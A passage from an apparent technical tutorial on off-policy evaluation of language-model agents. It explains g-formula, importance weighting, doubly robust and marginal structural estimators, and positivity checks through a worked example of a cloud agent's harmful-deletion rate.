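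*V* is harder to calculate for language models because it averages over everything the new agent might do next. Liu and colleagues could not get a full list of action probabilities from their models, so in their version of fitted Q evaluation they used the action with the highest predicted value. This evaluates an agent that always picks the action predicted to be best, regardless of what the new agent would do. In a safety study, this shortcut could leave out the mistakes the evaluator wants to count. Sampling several actions from the new model at each logged history and averaging their predicted values would be closer to the definition of *V*, but would require many more model calls.

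### Errors that fitted models introduce

The cloud example needs only a table of counts. With more variables, the analyst has to fit models, and a poor choice of model can go unnoticed. Suppose an analyst predicts harm with a linear regression on the warning and the second action, and assumes that proceeding adds the same risk with or without a warning. The regression estimates the added risk at 2.8 points, between the true values of 0.1 and 9, and the new agent's estimated harm rate falls to 1.29%. The model still passes the check described above, reproducing the old agent's 0.70% exactly, because its errors cancel under the old policy's mix of actions but not under the new policy's.

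The g-null paradox is a case in which common models are certain to be wrong. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, explain it with a treatment that has no effect on the outcome but does affect a confounder. The analyst uses a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model, which has an S-shaped curve, for the confounder. The g-formula then predicts an average outcome of

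θ₀ + θ₂*a*₁ + θ₃*a*₀ + θ₁ × logistic(β₀ + β₁*a*₀).

Since treatment has no effect, this prediction should be the same for every dose *a*₀. But a straight line can't cancel an S-shaped curve, so the prediction can be constant only if θ₁ or β₁ is zero. Neither is zero, because the confounder predicts the outcome (θ₁) and responds to the treatment (β₁). With a large enough sample, the analyst is almost certain to find an effect that doesn't exist.

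McGrath and colleagues measured the error in simulations with 10,000 people, ten follow-up times and an outcome averaging 500, using a treatment whose dose could vary continuously. The simplest models gave an average effect of 50 when the true effect was zero, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. The most flexible models reduced the error to −13.5, and 73% of their intervals included zero. An earlier simulation study had found negligible bias when treatment had no effect, so the size of the problem varies with the setting. A developer comparing two equally safe agents might likewise find a difference between them, and more logs would make it look more certain. The paradox disappears if the analyst can tabulate every combination, as in the cloud example, and flexible models are the best protection otherwise. A similar mismatch can arise when the treatment does have an effect.

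Errors also accumulate over long episodes, since a simulation feeds each predicted response into the next step. If a model gave a realistic response 99% of the time, only 74% of simulated 30-step episodes would contain no unrealistic responses. Errors in the other 26% could easily obscure a harm rate near 2%. Errors accumulate in the backward method too, because each regression is fitted to predictions from the regression for the following step.

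For safety work, the most dangerous weakness of a fitted model is that it produces estimates even where the logs have no data. If the old cloud agent had always asked after a warning, the g-formula would be undefined for an analyst working from a table of counts. With a model that assumes proceeding adds 0.1 points of risk, as it does when there is no warning, the new agent's estimated harm rate is 0.50%. With one that assumes proceeding doubles the odds of harm, the estimate is 0.66%. Both are far below 2.10%, and nothing in the logs would contradict either. The confidence intervals would probably also be reassuringly narrow, because thousands of well-covered jobs determine the coefficients.

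### When the history is text

One part of the g-formula suits language-model agents well, because the evaluator can give the new agent a history and get its next action instead of modeling its choices. The evaluator only has to predict the environment's responses. If the environment is ordinary software, the evaluator may be able to run a copy of it, as a later section describes, but people and changing web pages have to be modeled.

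Tabulation doesn't work for long text histories. Two of them almost never match, so the share of harms after a given history would usually be based on one episode. The analyst has to compress each history, and compression can discard the confounder. Liu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose text encoder can give nearly identical representations to two observations that differ only in a negation, even when they lead to completely different results. "Volume in use" and "volume not in use" would be such a pair.

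The log must also record the action that the software executed, which may differ from what the agent wrote. In one logged household task, the agent wrote that it would go to the garbage can, where it already was. The interface rejected the command and instead executed "go to cabinet 1", the closest match under its own scoring rule. A model trained on the written command would have learned that going to the garbage can has the effect of going to cabinet 1.

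#### A learned world model

Liu and colleagues built ADWM (autoregressive diffusion world model), a simulator for such agents. A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions. Many text-based world models write the next observation word by word, so an early mistake affects the rest. ADWM compresses each observation to 64 numbers and generates those for the next observation all at once by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. An adapter translates the result into a form the new agent can read. The agent then chooses an action, and the cycle repeats until the model predicts that the episode is over.

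They tested ADWM on four benchmarks: answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For each benchmark, they trained it on 256 to 744 episodes from older agents, which succeeded in only 3.5% to 12.5% of them. The new agents were publicly released models that had contributed no training episodes. To get agents of varying quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a model's actions with random ones. They then ran each version and measured how well the estimated ranking matched the actual one, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

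| Method | Mean rank correlation over six tests | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method (predicted rewards on logged states) | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust (predictions combined with weights) | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

ADWM did best on average and was the only method with a positive correlation in every test. But five of the six tests had only five versions to rank, and the 95% interval for the weakest result runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking versions by their share of random actions may also be too easy. Fitted Q evaluation scored about 0.9 in every test until the researchers removed a feature of the standard procedure that made its estimates fall automatically as that share rose.

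For a release decision, the estimated values matter more than the ranking, and they were far off. In one of the ALFWorld tests, real success fell from 25% with no random actions to zero when every action was random, while ADWM's estimate went from 79% to 78%. Because successes were rare, the researchers repeated successful episodes five times in the training data, which may have contributed to the error. They acknowledge that their measure tests the ranking and not the accuracy of the values. They also found no consistent relation between how well the model predicted held-out data and how accurate its final estimates were, so good held-out predictions were no assurance of accurate estimates here.

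ADWM steers the simulated environment towards observations after which the new agent would be likely to behave as the logged agent did. Liu and colleagues claim that with a perfect model and full-strength steering, this recovers the new agent's true distribution of episodes, but their proof wrongly omits the division by the old policy's probabilities. In the g-formula, the environment's response to an action is the same whichever agent took it, so a perfect model needs no steering. In the cloud example, full-strength steering would make warnings rarer because the two agents agree less about what to do after one. The chance of a warning after direct work would fall from 40% to 28%, and the estimated harm rate from 2.10% to 1.52%. In practice, the researchers used weaker steering, and removing it cut the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30, so it may compensate for other errors in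 an imperfect model.

#### Predicting how people respond

When an agent works with people, their replies are part of the environment, and a new agent may get replies that the old one never did. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model trained on people's reactions to some agents can predict reactions to others. In its mobile game, a bot plays a travel agent for ten rounds, each about a different hotel. The bot knows whether the hotel is good and shows the player one of the hotel's reviews. The player decides whether to go, then learns whether that was the right choice. The researchers collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people. They trained on data from 210 people who faced one set of six bots and tested on data from the other 35, who faced a different six.

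Their best-performing approach added simulated players to the human data. Each simulated player followed a mix of simple rules, such as trusting a bot whose reviews had recently proved accurate, and made more correct choices with experience. Adding these players raised one model's accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6% across all decisions. In hard cases, where copies of the model trained from different random starting points disagreed, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. Training on simulated players alone gave 78.6% accuracy across all decisions, lower than training on human data alone.

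Shapira and colleagues call this off-policy evaluation, but they predict individual choices, not a new bot's overall performance. In the g-formula, such predictions would supply the environment's factors. If errors were independent, a model with 83.6% accuracy would get all ten choices in a game right only 17% of the time. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but it would not remove a consistent bias, such as underestimating how much people trust a fluent new agent. The bots also used simple rules to choose from a fixed collection of reviews. Predicting how customers respond to a language model that writes its own messages would require extrapolating much further from the data.

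## Reweighting the logs: importance weights and marginal structural models

With weighting, the evaluator keeps the logged episodes and their real outcomes, but counts each episode more or less heavily depending on how typical its actions are of the new agent. This requires no predictions of how the environment will respond, unlike the g-formula, which can give a precise but wrong answer if its model of the environment is poor.

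### Why the environment's probabilities cancel

The probability of a path through a cloud job is the product of two π factors, for the agent's choices, and two p factors, for the warning and the outcome. To make the logs resemble the new agent's jobs, the evaluator multiplies each job by the probability of its path under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

*w* = [π_new(*a*₀) p(*l* | *a*₀) π_new(*a*₁ | *a*₀, *l*) p(*y* | *a*₀, *l*, *a*₁)] / [π_old(*a*₀) p(*l* | *a*₀) π_old(*a*₁ | *a*₀, *l*) p(*y* | *a*₀, *l*, *a*₁)].

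Both p factors appear above and below the line, so they cancel, leaving one ratio per decision:

*w* = [π_new(*a*₀) / π_old(*a*₀)] × [π_new(*a*₁ | *a*₀, *l*) / π_old(*a*₁ | *a*₀, *l*)].

The estimated harm rate is the average of *w* × *Y* over all the logged jobs, where *w* is the importance weight. This estimate is right on average because multiplying by the weight turns each path's probability under the old agent into its probability under the new one. Consistency, exchangeability and positivity must still hold.

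The new cloud agent works directly 1.6 times as often as the old one and proceeds after a warning five times as often, so the largest weight is 1.6 × 5 = 8.

| First action | Warning | Second action | Weight | Logged jobs | Logged harms | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | Proceeds | 8.00 | 200 | 20.0 | 160.0 |
| Direct | Yes | Asks | 0.89 | 1,800 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Direct | No | Proceeds | 1.69 | 2,700 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
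| Direct | No | Asks | 0.80 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dry run | Yes | Proceeds | 2.00 | 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Dry run | Yes | Asks | 0.22 | 900 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Dry run | No | Proceeds | 0.42 | 3,600 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Dry run | No | Asks | 0.20 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All | | | | 10,000 | 70.3 | 210.5 |

The weighted total gives the true rate, 2.10%. But 160 of the 210 weighted harms come from about 20 logged deletions, and each of these deletions moves the estimate by 0.08 percentage points. With logs of this size, the estimate would have a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.37 points. If the developer could run the new agent on 10,000 jobs and count the harms, the standard error would be 0.14 points.

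### How much the weighted logs are worth

The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. In the cloud example, the weights average 1 and their squares average 2.32, so 10,000 jobs have an effective sample size of about 10,000 / 2.32, or 4,300 (43%). The formula doesn't use outcomes, so it doesn't account for where the harms occur. Most of them occur where the weight is largest, so for estimating this particular harm, the logs are only as informative as about 1,500 runs of the new agent.

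Longer episodes make the problem far worse. Chen and colleagues show that if each job has several independent rounds of the same two decisions, the mean square of the whole weight is the mean square for one round raised to the power of the number of rounds.

| Rounds per job | Mean square of the weights | What 10,000 jobs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 800 |
| 5 | 67 | 150 |
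| 10 | 4,550 | 2 |

A real log of ten-round jobs would usually look better than the last row, because the episodes with the largest weights, up to a billion, are too rare to appear in it. Without them, the estimate would usually be too low.

Researchers who train language models on the models' own earlier outputs have the same problem. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a search agent whose training collapsed once the weights became highly variable. Shortly before the collapse, the ratios varied greatly on tokens used only for formatting. In a safety study, such tokens could add a lot of noise despite being irrelevant to harm.

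Weighting each token separately, as is standard in training, estimates a different quantity, as an earlier section showed. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) gives this quantity as the sum of each token's ratio times the reward. Even if the two models were identical and every ratio was 1, this sum would equal the harm rate times the number of tokens.

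### Weights that vary less

The simplest improvement is to self-normalise the estimate, which means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. Suppose a log has five episodes, and the only one that ended in harm has a weight of 8. The plain estimate of the harm rate is 8/5, or 160%. The self-normalised estimate can't exceed 100%. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that self-normalising lowers the variance but introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows.

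Self-normalising the weights does not make the estimates reliable for long episodes. In tests of the ADWM simulator, Liu and colleagues found that the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so the self-normalised estimate depended on a single episode. Its mean rank correlation was 0.48, but they attribute its positive correlations to ties that arose when some numbers became too small for the computer to represent.

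Per-decision weights use the fact that later actions can't change earlier outcomes. If a harmful deletion happens in round 3 of a ten-round job, the evaluator multiplies only the ratios up to round 3, which reduces the weight's mean square from 4,550 to 12.5. This requires a log that shows when each harm occurred, and it helps little when harm happens late. In the two-decision example, harm always comes at the end, so the weights stay the same.

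#### Reweighting situations instead of episodes

A more radical approach, introduced in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018), drops the product and reweights single steps by how often each policy visits a situation, or state, regardless of the path taken there. The paper gives an example with states arranged in a circle, where the old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one usually moves anticlockwise. If each does so with probability 0.9, the mean square of the episode weight passes a billion after ten steps. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so only the current action needs a correction, and the mean square of that correction stays at 8.1 however long the episode is.

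The evaluator usually has to estimate the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state to how often the old one does. Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition, which requires a state's ratio to equal the average, over all logged steps leading into it, of the previous state's ratio times the action's ratio. In the cloud logs, 2,000 warnings followed direct work (ratio 1.6) and 1,000 followed a dry run (ratio 0.4). The average is 1.2, which matches the true ratio because the new agent meets warnings in 36% of jobs and the old one in 30%. Every job in which the agent proceeded after a warning now gets a weight of 1.2 × 5 = 6, instead of 8 or 2 depending on its first action. The estimate is still 2.10%, and the effective sample size rises from 43% to 56%. When there are too many states to tabulate, the evaluator fits a function for the ratio and searches for violations of the balance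 condition, often with a second neural network.

This works in the cloud example because the first action affects harm only through the warning. The method assumes that the recorded state is Markov, meaning that what follows doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state. If a warning after a dry run signalled a riskier account than one after direct work, giving both the same weight would bias the result. The old policy must also visit every state that the new one visits. The original version estimates long-run averages or totals that discount later outcomes. Li and colleagues adapt it to episodes of limited length for auditing AI agents. They test it on simple simulated control tasks and on driving logs, where a modest set of measurements can describe the situation.

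For a language-model agent, anything earlier in the conversation may affect the next action, so the natural state is the whole history. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that relabelling the history as the state does not improve the best achievable precision. Without a more compact state, the exponential growth is unavoidable unless the two policies become more alike as the episode goes on. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, similarly conclude that when an environment's rules change over time, evaluation is feasible only if the two policies are close. Where the state is Markov and the rules are fixed, even one long episode can be enough. An evaluator of text agents can get this benefit only by compressing the history, which risks discarding a confounder.

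### Combining weights with predictions

A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction, as the g-formula does, and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. For a single decision, each episode contributes

*V̂*(*h*) + *w* × [*Y* − *Q̂*(*h*, *a*)],

where *V̂* is the predicted chance of harm under the new policy and *Q̂* is the prediction for the action that the old agent took. The bracket is the amount by which the prediction missed. Jiang and Li extend this to several decisions by applying the same correction at each step, working backwards from the outcome.

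The previous section described a faulty linear regression that put the new cloud agent's harm rate at 1.29%. Adding the average of its weighted errors, 0.81 percentage points, raises the estimate to 2.10%. A correct regression also protects the estimate against wrong weights. The weights would be wrong if, for example, the evaluator believed that the old agent proceeded after 20% of warnings when it did so after 10%.

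| Estimator | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 2.10% | 1.23% |
| Doubly robust, correct predictions | 2.10% | 2.10% |
| Doubly robust, faulty regression | 2.10% | 1.59% |

The evaluator's estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right, but hidden confounding usually makes both wrong, and then the estimate is wrong too. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) offers the same protection using state-visit ratios instead of episode weights.

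If the evaluator knows the old agent's probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are bad, provided they were fitted on separate data. The evaluator can split the log in two, fit the predictions on one half and correct them on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. The benefit of using predictions is then lower variance. On Mountain Car, a simulated driving task with up to 100 steps, Jiang and Li found that their estimator had smaller errors than the step-wise weighted estimates at all four degrees of similarity between the policies. On a sailing task, self-normalised weighting did as well as their estimator in two of the four cases.

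For rare harms, the gain may be slight. Even perfect predictions reduce the standard error in the cloud example only from 0.37 to 0.35 points. Good predictions remove the noise from the old agent's choice of action, but most of the noise here comes from which of the 200 heavily weighted jobs happen to end in a deletion. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can remove this second source of noise if the state is the whole history. Their lower bound on the variance contains the squared weights, so it too can grow exponentially with episode length.

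### One curve for many policies

So far, each estimate has been for one policy, but a developer can often adjust the agent before release, for example by making it ask more often. A marginal structural model describes how the average potential outcome varies across a family of policies or treatment plans. It is "marginal" because the averages are over the whole population, and "structural" because it concerns potential outcomes and not just associations in the data.

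Let *q* be the chance that the cloud agent proceeds after a warning, with everything else as in the new policy. Its harm rate is then

0.485% + 3.24% × *q*.

| *q* | Harm rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (as in the old policy) | 0.81% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 1.29% | 66% |
| 0.5 (the new policy) | 2.10% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 26% |
| 1 | 3.72% | 16% |

To estimate this line, the analyst calculates every job's weight at several values of *q* and fits a single line to all the weighted data. The developer can then calculate that, to keep harm below 1%, an agent must proceed after no more than about 16% of warnings. The table also shows that the line has least support at *q* = 1, where the 2,700 jobs in which the old agent asked after a warning have a weight of zero.

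*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced the method to epidemiologists, whose need for it is more pressing because ten yes-or-no treatment decisions allow 1,024 plans and few patients follow any given one. In the paper's example model, the log-odds of the outcome change in a straight line with the total dose, so two numbers replace 1,024 separate averages. If the true relation isn't a straight line, the model will be wrong for some plans even with perfect weights. For the cloud agent, the straight line is exact because the harm rate is an average over the agent's two possible choices after a warning.

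The basic weight for comparing fixed plans is 1 divided by the probability of the actions taken. A cloud job with direct work, a warning and no question to a human gets 1 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 20. Robins and colleagues strongly recommend stabilised weights instead, whose numerator is the probability of the same actions given only earlier actions. Half of all jobs begin with direct work, and the agent proceeds in 58% of those, so the stabilised weight is 20 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 5.8. The estimate stays unbiased if the marginal structural model is right, even if the numerator is wrong. But stabilising helps only when the model is simpler than the full list of plans. If every plan has its own average, the numerator multiplies all of a plan's weights by the same amount, which leaves the result unchanged.

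The model may include facts known at the start, such as the type of account, but not anything that happens later. A developer could validly fit separate lines for large and small customers, but not for jobs with and without warnings, because the agent's first action helps to cause the warnings. Weighting also fails when everyone in some situation receives the same treatment. For example, in a study of exposure to a factory chemical, workers who are off sick are never exposed.

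### G-estimation and advantages

Robins and colleagues recommend the third g-method, g-estimation, for both of these cases. It estimates the effect of each decision given the history, starting with the last decision. In the cloud logs, the analyst guesses how much risk proceeding adds after a warning and subtracts that amount from the outcome of every job in which the agent proceeded. A guess of 9 points makes the average adjusted outcome 1% whether the agent proceeded or asked, so 9 points is the estimate. With the second decision's effects removed, the analyst compares first actions and finds that direct work adds 0.18 points for an agent that always asks afterwards. Situations in which the old agent always did the same thing contribute nothing to the estimate. The method can therefore still run on such logs, but its implications for the missing action depend on the assumed form of the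 effect.

Reinforcement learning uses a similar quantity, the advantage function *Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*), which compares an action with the policy's average choice. After a warning, the new cloud agent has a 5.5% chance of causing harm on average, 10% if it proceeds and 1% if it asks. The advantages, measured in harm, are therefore +4.5 and −4.5 percentage points, and the gap between them is the same 9 points. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) estimates such contrasts between actions directly. At earlier decisions, the contrast depends on what the agent will do later. Direct work adds 0.18 points if the agent always asks afterwards but 1.06 points under the new policy. These contrasts can help a developer find the decisions that cause the most harm, but estimating a harm rate also requires a baseline.

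### Where the old agent's probabilities come from

Nobody records the probability that a doctor would prescribe a drug, so epidemiologists must estimate it. Robins and colleagues treat each day of each patient's follow-up as one observation and fit a logistic regression that predicts treatment from the patient's history. Imai and Ratkovic, in *Robust Estimation of Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, warn that results can be highly sensitive to errors in this model, because the weight multiplies the estimates from every period. If each ratio in a ten-step episode is 10% too high, the weight is 2.6 times its correct value. To reduce this sensitivity, they fit the propensities so that, after weighting, groups with different treatments have similar recorded histories. The number of these balance conditions grows exponentially with the number of periods, so they use an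 approximation for long studies.

A language model computes a probability for every token, and the log can store its logarithm. The stored number is useful only if it describes how the software actually chose the token. Suppose that, after a warning, the raw model gives "ask" a probability of 0.9 and "proceed" 0.1. A temperature setting below 1 makes the favoured option more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, and the chance of proceeding falls to 0.012. If the new agent proceeds with probability 0.5, the correct ratio is 0.5 / 0.012, or about 41. An evaluator who used the raw 0.1 would get 5 and underestimate the danger. Truncated sampling, which discards improbable options, can cause a worse error. If the software keeps only the most probable options that together reach 90%, the logged agent never proceeds after a warning. Positivity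 then fails, but an evaluator who relied on the raw probability of 0.1 would not notice.

#### How recomputed probabilities go wrong

If the log contains only the text, the evaluator can recompute the probabilities by running the text through the old model. They may differ from the original probabilities even with the same weights, text and settings. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. Serving and training software add in different orders, and serving software often stores intermediate results at lower precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) adds that a model generates tokens one at a time but processes finished text in parallel. In models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, a tiny difference can also change which subnetworks process the token.

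*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap between the log-probabilities computed by the serving software and the training software. The gap is small on average, but for a few tokens it is close to 1.0, which changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7. In one sentence, the serving software produced the word "that", while the training software gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by line breaks. The number of requests that the server handles together can also change the result. Using the same model code on both sides and fixing the order of every addition removed the mismatch but reduced speed somewhat.

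These errors matter most for rare actions. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the mismatch as a shift in a token's log-odds. A shift of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.01 by 22% but one of 0.99 by 0.2%. Small errors can also add up over a long text. If the log-probabilities of 200 tokens are each off by 0.01 in the same direction, the weight is wrong by a factor of 7.4.

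A useful test is to evaluate the old model as if it were the new one, since every weight should then be exactly 1. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran this test with recomputed probabilities in *Causal Judge Evaluation* and got an effective sample size of 26% instead of 100%. Numerical errors alone therefore reduced the effective sample size more than the entire change of policy did in the cloud example.

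It is safest to save the old agent's probabilities when it acts, after temperature and truncation are applied. The evaluator still has to compute the new model's probabilities for the old agent's text, and should do so with the software and settings that will run the new model after release.

### Logs with no recorded probabilities

Many agent logs contain no probabilities, and the old model may no longer be available. The evaluator then has to estimate the probabilities, as epidemiologists do. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students used a language-model health coach that could search the web, run code on their fitness data or send email. The log had 350 turns, and the students rated 280 of them from one to five stars.

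The researchers weighted the coach's choice of tool (none, search, code or email) and style (concise or detailed) in each turn, rather than its text. They trained classifiers to predict both choices from the conversation and the user's characteristics, and used the predictions as the old policy's probabilities. On a standard measure of calibration, the predictions were off by 5 percentage points for style and 16 for tools. An error of 16 points is serious for a rare choice, because if the coach used a tool with probability 0.05 and the classifier gave 0.21, the weight would be about a quarter of what it should be. The researchers also capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The small number of capped weights doesn't show that the weights were accurate, since overestimating the probability of rare choices also makes weights smaller.

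The researchers compared four policies, using self-normalised weights for tool results and a doubly robust estimator for satisfaction. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.30 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.52), while never using one scored 0.04. But never using a tool did better on both tool results and satisfaction when they were reported separately. The combined score gave these components different importance for users with high and low health literacy, so the ranking depended on that choice as well as on the logs.

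The average also hid differences between users. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their abilities, the estimates for always using a tool were worse on both measures, and much worse on satisfaction. Safety evaluations should check for this kind of harm to a subgroup, but this study is too small to establish it. It had seven users in four groups, so at least one group had only one member.

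Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately and do not claim to estimate the value of whole conversations. Their weights, like separate token weights, correct for the choice made at each turn but not for the old coach's influence on the conversation before it. To correct for that influence, they would have had to multiply the estimated ratios across turns, which would have compounded the classifiers' errors in a dataset of only 23 sessions.

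## Checking whether the logs cover the new policy

Weighting can only use logged episodes, so if the new agent will do something that the old one never did, the weighted harm rate leaves it out. Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 intensive-care studies. Only 20 reported a check for such gaps, and 11 of those 20 did not name the condition they were checking, which is called positivity.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

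A structural gap is an action that the old policy could not take in some situation, so its probability there is zero. A chance gap is an action that the old policy could have taken but that rarely or never appears in the logs because it was improbable. *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator* (Wang, Petersen and colleagues, 2006) calls the first a theoretical violation and the second a practical one. Doctors never give pregnant women a drug that causes birth defects, which is a structural gap. If a study happens to include only five Hispanic women and none of them receives the treatment, that is a chance gap. A study ten times as large would probably include some treated Hispanic women, but still no pregnant women taking the drug.

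In medicine, a structural gap often involves a question that nobody needs to answer. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of hysterectomy for people born without a uterus. With agents, the gap may matter because the new policy may do what the old one could not. A permission filter may have blocked a command that the new agent can run, or greedy decoding may have ruled out every choice but one. Gaps can also depend on the date. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, and one of its analyses includes patients from before one of the drugs was available. This choice moved the results further from the main analysis than any other choice the researchers varied. An evaluator could make the same mistake by pooling logs from before and after an agent received a deletion tool.

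In the cloud example, more data would improve the estimate if the old agent rarely proceeded alone after a warning, but not if it never did. Suppose it proceeded alone after 0.1% of warnings instead of 10%. Its 10,000 jobs would include about three such cases, and in 74% of logs of this size, none of those cases would involve a harmful deletion. The weighted estimate of the new agent's harm rate would then be about 0.3%. In the remaining logs, each such deletion would have a weight of 200 or 800 and add 2 or 8 percentage points to the estimate. The average estimate over all possible logs is the true 2.10%, but most single logs give an estimate far from it. A million jobs would contain about 300 cases and 30 deletions, which would reduce the standard error to 0.36 percentage points. If the old agent never proceeded alone after a warning, a million jobs would give the same wrong estimate as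 10,000, with a narrower confidence interval.

An evaluator can't always distinguish the two kinds of gap from counts alone. An agent that proceeds after 0.1% of warnings has a 5% chance of never proceeding in 3,000 warnings. To tell which kind of gap it is, the evaluator needs the old agent's probabilities, or its filters and sampling settings.

### When the missing action is the dangerous one

Suppose, then, that the old cloud agent always asked a human after a warning, and that everything else is as before.

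| Warning and second action | Old: jobs | Old: harms | Weighted jobs | Weighted harms | New: true harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, asks | 700 | 0.7 | 320 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No warning, proceeds | 6,300 | 12.6 | 6,080 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Warning, asks | 3,000 | 30.0 | 1,800 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Warning, proceeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 43.3 | 8,200 | 30.5 | 210.5 |

The old agent's harm rate is now 0.43%. Weighting puts the new agent's rate at 0.30%, or 0.37% if the evaluator self-normalises, so the new agent looks safer than the old one. Its true rate is still 2.10%, almost five times the old rate. The three rows with data are correct. The new agent asks after only half of its warnings, so weighting correctly reduces the influence of the risky jobs where the agent asked. Jobs where the agent proceeds alone after a warning should make up for that reduction, but the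 logs contain none.

The estimate also looks precise. Its standard error is 0.05 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.4%.

The evaluator can detect the error from the mean weight. Importance weights turn the old agent's mix of jobs into the new agent's, and both mixes add up to 100%, so the weights should average 1. Here they average 0.82, and the missing 0.18 is the share of the new agent's jobs in which it proceeds after a warning. In general, if the probabilities are exact, the expected shortfall is the share of the new policy's episodes that the old policy could never have produced. Self-normalising the weights forces their mean to 1 and hides the shortfall, so the evaluator should calculate the mean first.

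### Six checks, from simple to elaborate

The next table shows the results of the simpler checks on three versions of the cloud logs. In the first, the old agent proceeds after 10% of warnings, as in the running example. In the second, it never proceeds after a warning. In the third, it proceeds after 0.1% of warnings. The log for the third contains three such cases, as expected, and none ended in a deletion.

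| Check | 10% | Never | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest propensity of any action the new agent takes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Mean weight (should be 1) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Largest weight | 8 | 1.7 | 800 |
| Effective sample size | 43% | 68% | 0.8% |
| Warnings after direct work, weighted (should be 40%) | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Estimated harm rate (truth: 2.10%) | 2.10% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

**Propensities by situation.** The evaluator starts by listing how often each agent takes each action in each kind of situation. This is the only check that shows where a gap is and, if the probabilities are exact, whether it is structural. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* similarly suggests comparing the distributions of propensities to find groups of patients with violations or near violations. But too coarse a grouping can hide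 a gap. If the old agent sometimes proceeded after minor warnings and never after serious ones, a single row for "warning" would show a positive probability of proceeding. Errors in the recorded probabilities also carry over to the list. With the truncated sampling described earlier, it would show the raw model's 0.1 for an action that the software never allows.

**Mean weight.** In that case the mean weight would be 0.84, so this check can expose a gap even if the evaluator doesn't know where to look. It is less useful for rare behaviour. If the new agent entered a gap in one job in 1,000 and always caused a deletion there, the true harm rate would be 0.1 percentage points above the estimate, but the mean weight would be 0.999. With 10,000 jobs, random variation in the weights could easily move the mean that far from 1. Long episodes make the mean noisier. For the ten-round jobs in the previous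 section, its standard error is about 0.67, so a mean of 0.82 would not be evidence of a gap.

**Largest weights.** In the log with three rare cases, those cases carry 18% of the total weight. Reading the most heavily weighted episodes takes little time and shows whether the estimate depends on dangerous behaviour or on something trivial, such as formatting. This check can't find a structural gap, because an action the old agent never took has no weight. If the old agent never proceeds after warnings, the largest weight falls from 8 to 1.7, which looks like an improvement even though the log no longer contains that behaviour.

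**Effective sample size.** This measure also fails to detect actions missing from the logs. It rises from 43% to 68% when the logs no longer include the dangerous action, because the remaining episodes have more similar weights. A low value is a warning, but a high value means only that the logged episodes have similar weights.

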